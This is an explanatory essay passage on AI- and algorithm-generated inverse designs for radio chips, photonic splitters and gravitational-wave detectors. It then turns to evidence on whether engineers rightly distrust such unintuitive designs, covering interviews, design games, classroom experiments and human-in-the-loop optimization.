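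Near 8.2 gigahertz, where the filter begins to block the signal, standing waves appeared in the metal. At 10 gigahertz the field was concentrated near the input, and little power reached the output. Zhou and colleagues say the filter only partly resembles a standard one made of coupled transmission lines. They are less sure what the scattered pixels do, but think these pixels slow the wave by storing charge, which would let a small filter behave like a larger one.

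### Amplifiers on boards and chips

A power amplifier is a harder test than a filter because the metal pattern has to work with transistors. Modern radio signals have brief peaks far above their average power, and a simple amplifier wastes much of its energy between the peaks. A Doherty amplifier reduces this waste by running one transistor all the time and turning on a second at high power. A metal network called a combiner adds their outputs and changes the electrical load on each transistor.

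Engineers normally build a combiner as a chain of sections, each with its own task. Zhou, Chang and Widén first used data on how the transistors behave with different loads to work out what the whole combiner had to do. They then searched for a single 15-by-15-pixel pattern that would do it. Their neural network learned from 77,000 simulated patterns, which took about 129 hours to calculate. This saves little time for one search, but the trained network can be reused for other combiners on the same kind of board.

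They built two amplifiers, which both delivered more than 25 watts at 2.75 gigahertz and, at best, turned more than 74 per cent of the supply power into radio output. At an eighth of full power, both were still more than 52 per cent efficient. In theory, a perfect amplifier of a simple type called class B reaches 78.5 per cent at full power but only 28 per cent at an eighth. Most of this advantage comes from the Doherty arrangement, which engineers have used for decades, and not from the pixels. The measurements do show that one strange-looking piece of metal can replace the usual chain.

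The same group has had similar results with other types of power amplifier. Zhou, Chang and colleagues measured an output of about 14 watts and an efficiency of 74 per cent in *AI-Assisted Deep-Learning-Based Design of High-Efficiency Class F Power Amplifiers*. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) reports a measured output of about 25 watts that varied by only about 7 per cent either way across the amplifier's frequency range.

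These are circuit boards a few centimetres across. A group at Princeton University led by Kaushik Sengupta had earlier used the method on silicon chips, at much higher frequencies. The group's first large demonstration was an amplifier with a "seemingly arbitrary-looking" patch of metal between the transistors and the output. According to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), the amplifier produced 47 to 89 milliwatts from 30 to 94 gigahertz, a remarkable range in which the highest frequency is more than three times the lowest. Its efficiency was 16 to 24.7 per cent. But these figures depend on the transistors as well as the metal, so they don't measure how accurately the network predicted the metal's behaviour.

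In 2024 the Princeton group and a colleague at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras described a more general version in Nature Communications. Its network could predict how a flat metal shape with ports in any position would behave, including how it would radiate, so the same tool could design antennas as well as filters and splitters. MathWorks' *Can AI create better wireless chip designs than humans?* explains that the group ran the training simulations on the university's computer cluster. Searching for a design with the trained network then took minutes. A commercial foundry made the chips with a standard 90-nanometre process.

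It is harder to establish how much better these chips are than conventional ones. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, says that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* says only that some rival or exceed conventional designs. The weaker claim is easier to believe, because Sengupta is describing his own work and chips from different laboratories differ in their transistors and frequencies as well as in their metal. A fairer comparison would put a conventional metal layout and a pixelated one on the same chip, with identical transistors.

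Sengupta told an interviewer that "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also warned of pitfalls that human designers still have to correct. MathWorks mentions faulty or inefficient arrangements, and "hallucinations" that add elements that don't work. Designers can catch a surrogate model's errors at fairly little expense by running the full simulator on the finished design before paying a foundry to make it.

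### Seven layers and no neural network

Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi at the University of Southern California design radio chips without a neural network. Their program, described in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026), starts from a familiar shape such as a spiral and adds or removes metal at random. It runs a full simulation after each change and keeps the change only if the circuit improved. The program works on up to seven layers of metal at once, while the earlier Princeton designs used one. It considers only layouts that an existing foundry can make.

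Chenna estimates that simulating enough examples to train a network for these layouts would take decades, which is a good reason to do without one. A network doesn't need to be trained on most of the possible patterns if it can learn how neighbouring pixels affect each other. The Doherty combiner had about 5 × 10^67 possible patterns, and 77,000 examples were enough. Gruet's argument that no set of examples could be large enough, because one component has 10^324 possible layouts, is therefore weak.

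Tower Semiconductor has made several of the chips. One, an amplifier smaller than a grain of rice, is more than 30 per cent efficient at the frequencies car radar uses. Another amplifies faint incoming signals in the bands for 5G and the planned 6G. Each of its stages looks wrong by textbook standards, but they work well together. Gruet wrote for the university's own news service and gives few measurements, but the first amplifier won the best paper award at a leading conference on radio chips in 2025.

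Hashemi has designed such chips by hand for nearly 30 years. Asked to explain why the computer's design is better, he replied, "at this time, no, I can't." Altshuler and Linden could likewise simulate their crooked wire but not explain it. The scans of the pixelated filter suggest that an explanation is sometimes possible, though that filter had only one patterned layer and 169 pixels.

Newer systems automate more of the work. Boing Boing reports that the Princeton group now uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce a structure ready for manufacture in about six minutes. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* describes a system that also chooses the circuit, which the engineer used to do before the search began. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards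 for good results.

### A wavelength splitter smaller than a bacterium's neighbourhood

*Inverse design and demonstration of a compact and broadband on-chip wavelength demultiplexer* (Piggott, Lu and colleagues, 2015) describes a splitter that sorts infrared light by wavelength. Light enters through one silicon channel, and the device sends wavelengths near 1,300 nanometres into one output and those near 1,550 into another. Sending several wavelengths down one optical fibre multiplies the data it can carry, but the receiver has to separate them. The splitter is 2.8 micrometres square, while conventional ones are tens or hundreds of micrometres across.

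The team asked for more than 90 per cent of the light to reach the correct output and less than 1 per cent the wrong one. The program first looked for light fields that met these targets even if they broke Maxwell's equations, then reduced the violation as far as it could to produce a starting design. A gradient search improved this design, first allowing materials partway between silicon and air, and later only silicon or air at each point.

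In the last stage, the program scored the device at ten wavelengths instead of two. The team hoped this would also make it less sensitive to manufacturing errors. If every dimension of a device grows by 1 per cent, it responds to light of a given wavelength much as the original responded to light with a wavelength about 1 per cent shorter, so a design that works over a range of wavelengths can tolerate some error in size. The whole process took about 36 hours on one computer with three graphics cards.

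Piggott and colleagues made three copies and measured a loss of 2 to 4 decibels, so 40 to 63 per cent of the light reached the correct output. The target was 90 per cent, a loss of less than 0.5 decibels. They report that the real devices did somewhat worse than the simulation, but show the simulated loss only as a curve. The devices still separated the wavelengths well, with 16 to 50 times as much light in the correct output as in the wrong one.

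The team blames imperfect fabrication. Two holes next to the input, each meant to be about 100 nanometres wide, were missing from the finished device. Holes this small can matter because light with a wavelength of 1,300 nanometres in air has a wavelength of about 370 nanometres in silicon, so each hole should have been more than a quarter of a wavelength across. An equivalent mistake in the pixelated microwave filter would cover several pixels. The three copies also performed very similarly, which suggests a shared cause rather than random damage. Simulating the device again without the two holes would show how much of the loss their absence explains.

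*Inverse design and demonstration of a compact on-chip narrowband three-channel wavelength demultiplexer* (2017) describes a later Stanford device that separates three wavelengths. Four copies performed consistently, which the paper cites as evidence that the design tolerates fabrication errors. The result is better evidence that the process is repeatable, because copies made in the same way can all have the same error.

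### Gravitational-wave detectors in simulation

A new radio chip costs far less to try than a new gravitational-wave detector. Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as black hole collisions. Each LIGO detector in the United States detects them by sending laser light back and forth along two perpendicular four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

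Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for better arrangements of a detector's lasers and mirrors. Ten optical elements can form more than 100 million layouts, and a gradient can't lead from one layout to another. The team therefore started from a grid of cells, each with a beamsplitter (a mirror that reflects part of the light and passes the rest) surrounded by four ordinary mirrors. A mirror that passes all the light has no effect, so a program can turn one layout into another by gradually adjusting how much light the mirrors pass. The density method similarly removes material by gradually reducing its density to zero.

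A three-by-three grid of cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers. The program ran 1,000 gradient searches at a time from a shared pool of designs, choosing good designs more often as starting points. It added a little noise to help the searches escape local optima, and it simplified designs by removing parts that had no effect on sensitivity. The searches used about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

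Krenn and colleagues compared the new layouts with Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency range, so that a new layout couldn't outperform it just by having better settings. This was a fairer baseline than many such studies use. The gains in this table are all simulated, and each is the largest gain at any frequency in its range.

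| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Best gain over tuned Voyager | Best gain over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Mergers of very early black holes | 10–30 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| After neutron stars merge | 800–3,000 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

Average gains can be much smaller. They were 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for merged neutron stars. A detector that can sense events 4.1 times as far away covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it might observe 69 times as many. However, the team gave up half the sensitivity of the neutron star design to make it simpler. If the loss were the same at every frequency, the factor of 69 would fall to about 9.

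The search also exposed weaknesses in its scoring. When the program checked too few frequencies, it produced detectors with very narrow peaks of sensitivity at exactly those frequencies, much like Drela's airfoils with a bump for each flight condition. Checking 100 frequencies prevented this. The simplified designs also had "unacceptably high" thermal noise, caused by the random motion of atoms in the mirrors' coatings. The main comparison had not included this noise. The team reran the search with mirrors at least 5 metres apart instead of 10 centimetres, because longer distances allow wider beams, which average out more of the motion. The general-purpose design still needs better coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies.

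### From "ridiculous" to an old Russian idea

Rana Adhikari, who had helped optimise LIGO, told Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first designs were a mess, with "no sense of symmetry, beauty, anything." Even after the team had tidied them up, he said, he would have called one ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. He said this in 2025, when he already knew how the design worked.

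It took the team months to understand the design, which sends light through an extra three-kilometre ring before it reaches the detector. Adhikari's group realised that the ring probably reduces quantum noise, the unavoidable randomness of light, by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tested in an experiment. Many of the other designs feed laser light into the arms from the side, which allows weaker lasers. One uses two 36-watt lasers, where Voyager needs one 152-watt laser. Keeping two lasers exactly in step may be too difficult with current technology, but splitting the beam of a single laser would avoid the problem.

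Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive all along if its builders had known of these ideas. That is far less than the gains in the table, which apply to particular frequencies and leave out thermal noise, but it would still have let LIGO search a volume of space a third to a half larger.

Neither the paper nor Quanta's article describes a built version of any of these layouts. Krenn and colleagues argue that most would fit within LIGO's existing sites without new kilometre-long tunnels. They add that researchers still need to study whether the detectors can be controlled and how much light loss they can tolerate. Some designs also use mirrors weighing only 10 grams, which would be hard to keep cold under intense laser light.

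A smaller experiment from Krenn's group has been built, and it worked. It involves entanglement, in which two particles share a single quantum state. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and others proposed a way to entangle two photons that have never interacted. Their method starts with two entangled pairs and measures one photon from each, which leaves the other two entangled. Krenn's student Soren Arlt used a program to search for the best way to do this, and the design it found looked nothing like Zeilinger's. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn told Quanta Magazine.

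The program had found a simpler arrangement that uses the interference of several photons, an effect from another area of optics. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed that the arrangement should work. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment and that the photons became entangled as predicted.

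## Why do engineers distrust such designs, and how good is their judgement?

Krenn was convinced that the entanglement experiment his program designed was wrong, but it worked. The expert who rejected the evolved rock layouts was right. We can't tell from such stories how often engineers' doubts are correct, because people mostly retell the striking ones.

These doubts also call for different evidence. Sometimes an engineer thinks the design will break or won't do its job. In other cases, the engineer may believe that it works but can't show that it will keep working in conditions nobody has tested. A good load test can show whether a bracket will break under that load, but it is much less help to an engineer worried about the next ten years.

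### The reasons engineers give

Saadi and Yang (2023), in *Generative Design: Reframing the Role of the Designer in Early-Stage Design Process*, interviewed six designers who use commercial generative design software, two each from mechanical engineering, industrial design and architecture. Because they already used the software, they were probably less suspicious of it than many of their colleagues, but they still had doubts.

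One engineer rejected a result because a narrow neck in it "looks kind of suspicious". Another was "skeptical that these were thick enough" and thickened part of the design by hand. These doubts concern performance, and a finite element analysis could check them.

Missing requirements caused trouble too. One designer wanted a part that could survive being shaken and thrown off a building. The software accepted only steady loads, so the designer substituted six separate loads at every hole. Another noticed after an early run that some forces were missing from the problem. According to Saadi and Yang, designers using traditional methods would have allowed for such things by intuition. Engineers who distrust a design for this reason are also doubting its performance, and Drela's airfoils show how reasonable that doubt is.

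A design that is hard to manufacture can raise both kinds of doubt. The finished part may perform worse than the computed one if a workshop can't make the shape accurately, and even a sound part is hard to approve if an inspector can't reach its inner surfaces. One of the six designers chose a less efficient result because it would be easier to make, and another added clearance for the screwdriver needed to assemble the product.

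LADEE's engineers said they listed its evolved antennas as a risk because the antennas had no service record, which is purely a problem of assurance.

Engineers also object that they can't see how a design works. *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (Ha, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of structural engineers and of the aerospace, car and steel industries. Respondents were generally willing to use automated design tools more, but were held back by lack of time, the learning curve and tools that were "too black-box".

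Calling a design a "black box" can mean that nobody can follow how the program found it, or that nobody can explain how it works. A topology-optimized bracket is usually a black box only in the first sense, because ordinary stress analysis shows what load each member carries. Thompson's tone circuit was a black box in both senses. For an engineer who has to predict failures, not knowing how a design works is a much bigger problem than not knowing how the program found it.

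Finally, someone has to approve the design. There is no known record of an engineer refusing to approve a part because a computer had optimized it. The nearest example is LADEE's list, which shows a project accepting the risk of new designs in writing. But having to sign would understandably make people cautious. Suppose a failure would cost 99 times as much as a lighter part would save. Approving the part then makes sense only if its chance of failing is below 1 per cent, so an engineer who is 95 per cent sure that it works should still refuse. That refusal would be weak evidence of whether the engineer had misjudged the design.

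### Painting a structure by hand

Nobel-Jørgensen, Christiansen and colleagues suspected that people's intuition about optimal structures is "often led astray", and made a game to find out (*Improving Topology Optimization using Games*, 2013). The player sees loads and supports and paints material between them, trying to make the stiffest structure before time runs out. Players who use too much material score zero. Otherwise, the score rises as the structure's compliance falls, and it updates as they paint. Colours show how heavily each part of the structure is loaded.

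In *Improving topology optimization intuition through games* (2016), Nobel-Jørgensen, Malmgren-Hansen and colleagues analysed 6,962 games that 611 people played on 20 levels. They divided each score by the best that any player achieved on the same level, so a score of 0.5 means that the structure was twice as compliant as the best player's. The table gives some of the average scores.

| Games already played | Average score | Games analysed |
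|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0.38 | 2,802 |
| 20–30 | 0.48 | 898 |
| 40–50 | 0.45 | 333 |
| 70–80 | 0.60 | 113 |
| 90–100 | 0.52 | 84 |

Players improved with practice by an estimated 0.0024 a game, or about 0.24 over 100 games, after allowing for differences between players and between levels in a statistical model. Some of this gain may have come from learning the controls or remembering solutions to similar levels, which the analysis couldn't separate from better intuition. Few people played long enough to give reliable figures for the highest numbers of games.

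The scores compare players only with one another, so they don't show how far people fall short of an optimizer. They are also weak evidence of whether a player could judge a finished design, since someone who sees the score change after each stroke can succeed by trial and error. The researchers didn't compare engineers with beginners, and they left the original question of where intuition goes wrong for later work. One level, the Zhou–Rozvany problem, would suit that question well. It is one of the few problems whose best solution is known, and many optimization programs get it wrong.

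### Students against an optimizer

In *Using topology optimization in an undergraduate class-room setting*, Subedi and Suresh (2021) compared people with an optimizer. They asked 71 engineering students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to lighten a steel L-shaped bracket that had to withstand two loads. Working by hand, the students removed material from areas with low stress and ran a finite element analysis after each cut to check that the bracket would not bend permanently. This took more than five hours, and on average they still needed 56.22 per cent of the original material.

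The same students then used topology optimization software and traced its rough output to make a clean shape. They finished within a two-hour laboratory session with an average of 50.18 per cent of the material, and their results varied less.

The saving in time is convincing, but the saving in material is harder to interpret. The exercise set a target of 50 per cent, so the students may have stopped there when the optimizer could have gone further. They had already spent hours on the same bracket, and the software came from Suresh's own laboratory. Because the participants were students working with a stress map, the experiment doesn't show how well an experienced engineer can judge an unfamiliar shape.

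### Letting engineers mark what worries them

Dat Ha and Josephine Carstensen at MIT developed human-informed topology optimization, which lets engineers act on their suspicions while the program is still working. The usual density method runs for 50 rounds, then pauses so that the engineer can judge the design. The engineer circles a worrying region and sets a larger minimum thickness there. The program then solves the problem again with the same total amount of material. It may thicken the suspect member, merge it with a neighbour or remove it.

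This has an advantage over thickening a finished part by hand, because the optimizer can rearrange the rest of the part to suit the change. The optimizer still minimizes only compliance, so a separate buckling calculation can test whether the engineer's intervention helped. In an early example, thickening the compressed member of a short cantilever doubled its calculated buckling load. Optimizing directly for buckling did better but took 420 minutes instead of 20.

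Ha and colleagues later tried the method on an L-shaped bracket. They tripled the minimum thickness around its longest member, which was in compression, and the calculated buckling load rose by 39 per cent. The process took 344 seconds, only 15 more than a conventional run. However, they seem to have compared the new bracket with the unfinished design at the point where the run was paused, so some of the gain may have come from completing the optimization.

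These examples show that a good intervention can improve a design on a test outside the optimizer's score, but not how often practising engineers would make one. The developers chose the examples and knew that long compressed members tend to buckle. They also found that choosing a region that improves performance isn't always easy, and that a poor choice can make the design worse. In one cantilever, marking four regions instead of one raised the compliance by 31 per cent.

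The 2026 version adds a neural network that suggests which region to mark. Ha and colleagues call it a model of human preferences, but a program made the choices it learned from. The program marked the longest member in each design, producing 109,722 examples, and the team trained the network on 70 per cent of them. The longest member is a sensible choice if it is in compression, but a long member in tension can't buckle, and thickening it would take material from places that need it more. The engineer can change the suggested region, so the method still depends on the engineer's judgement. Ha and colleagues have not yet formally compared the new version with other methods.

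Wang (2025) began to collect real choices with an online survey in *Data Acquisition for Enhancing Human-Informed Topology Optimization*. In a preliminary trial, 13 professionals and engineering students modified optimized designs and explained why. They tended to pick similar regions, though for different reasons. Wang considers the group too small for any statistical conclusion. Agreement also wouldn't prove that they were right, because engineers with similar training can make the same mistake.

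A design's appearance can also give people false confidence. One of the six interviewed designers said that sharp edges can make a part look more resistant than it is.

### Trusting a program too much

An engineer can also accept a bad design too easily. Another of the six designers adjusted the software's inputs as well as possible and then trusted the result without checking it, though such trust may be justified.

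Carnegie Mellon University's *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* summarises experiments in which teams designed truss bridges with or without help from AI. The assisted teams did better at first, but the unassisted teams caught up and sometimes overtook them. Teams that were already good did worse with AI, and the summary mentions mental overload and misplaced confidence. People also often blamed themselves for the AI's poor advice and kept relying on it.

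Another of the university's projects, *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, used a truss task in which people accepted or rejected an AI's suggestions. It starts from the observation that designers often misjudge the AI's ability, their own, or both. To study the same problem, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave 100 people 30 chess puzzles to solve with AI assistance, in *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions*.

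These experiments suggest that people are poor at deciding when to follow a program's advice. It is less clear how far the findings apply to optimized parts, because an engineer reviewing a bracket has the finished shape and can order a load test, while a chess player has to decide on one move at a time.

### Are experts any better?

No known experiment has had experienced engineers and beginners judge the same unfamiliar designs before physical tests showed which were sound. One interviewed designer believed that expert users can tell when a structure looks good on screen but will be too fragile, but this is only a plausible opinion.

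The evidence on explanation is just as limited. One designer told Saadi and Yang that changing the inputs and watching the results built both confidence and understanding. Another tried 37 sets of inputs before settling on a design. Nobody measured whether this made their judgements more accurate, and it could have raised their confidence without doing so.

A proper experiment would have to count the faults that engineers miss as well as their false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 optimized designs have a serious fault, and that an engineer objects to 8 of these and to 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only 8 of the 35 objections are correct, or 23 per cent, but only 2 of the 65 designs that pass the review are faulty, or about 3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent before it. The objections are useful if they lead to further tests, but automatically rejecting all 35 designs would discard 27 sound ones.

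Expert knowledge may be most useful when experts can state it as cause and effect. *Causally-guided evolutionary optimization and its application to antenna array design* (Chabuk, Reggia and colleagues, 2012) tested this on an antenna made of a row of identical straight wires. The team included Lohn and Linden, who had worked on the ST5 antenna. The search could change the number of wires, their length, their spacing and their height above a metal plate.

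Antenna experts know that the wrong wire length can cause a high standing wave ratio, while the other three variables have little effect on it. One search program used this knowledge by becoming more likely to change the length when a candidate's ratio was above 3. It found optimal designs significantly more often than an otherwise identical search without this rule, and used less computing. The team had recognised that expert advice might lead the search away from the best designs, but this rule only made changes to the length more likely and didn't forbid anything. The test was simulated. The rule was also established knowledge about a conventional type of antenna, and a hunch about a strange shape may be much less reliable.

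### Removing one worry at a time

Thompson and Layzell make the best case against demanding a full explanation before using a design. An evolved circuit may not divide into parts with separate functions, so they recommend asking narrower questions that matter to its users, such as whether it could suddenly malfunction after hours of normal operation. They could answer that question for the tone discriminator without knowing how it measured time, because every high pulse resets its logic.

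Engineers can investigate such designs in many ways, such as varying the supply voltage, replacing part of a circuit, or using a radio receiver to detect rapid electrical activity inside a chip. An evolutionary search also leaves evidence that a human designer might not. Its last population may contain several versions of the same circuit, and comparing them can help show which features matter.

When analysis can't rule out a failure, Thompson and Layzell suggest limiting the damage with a simpler circuit that engineers can check thoroughly. This circuit would monitor for the failure and reset the evolved circuit to a safe state. The method would work only for failures that the simpler circuit can detect, and a reset would do little for a mechanical part, such as a bracket, that has already broken.

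Their argument is persuasive because they treat trust as a matter of degree. But each analysis removes only the worry it addresses. The tone discriminator still drifted with temperature and did worse on another chip, so anyone using it would have had to control its temperature and test every copy.
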